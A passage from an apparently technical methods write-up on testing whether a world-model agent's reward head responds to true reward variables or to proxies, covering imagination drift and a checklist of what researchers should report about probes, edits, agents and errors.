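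Drift could also mislead a test for proxies. In a rollout that begins with the coin in the middle of the level, the imagined coin might gradually shift to the wall. The head would then predict a reward at the wall, which would be correct for the imagined state but wrong for the real level. The researcher can distinguish this from a head that ignores the coin by probing for the coin's position at every imagined step.

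### What to report

Other researchers can check a verdict on a reward head only if they know which states it covers and how the tests were done. At a minimum, they need:

- The reward variables and proxies, with the source of each label and the time step it belongs to.
- The exact vector behind each result, such as $h$, the sampled $z$, the category probabilities or a layer of the head.
- The policy that collected the data, the number of episodes, how they were split, and the number of states in each combination of variable and proxy.
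- The class of probe, its size and penalty, and its score on a control task.
- The same probe's scores on the raw observations, on an untrained network and, if possible, on a world model trained without reward.
- The method and size of each edit, and the signed change in predicted reward for the variable, the proxy and random directions.
- The number of separately trained agents, with a result for each. The hardware belongs here too, since one of Smolyanskiy and Shock's configurations collapsed on one graphics card but not on another with the same seed.
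- The head's error on posterior latents and at several depths of imagination, with separate figures for rare events and for decoupled states.
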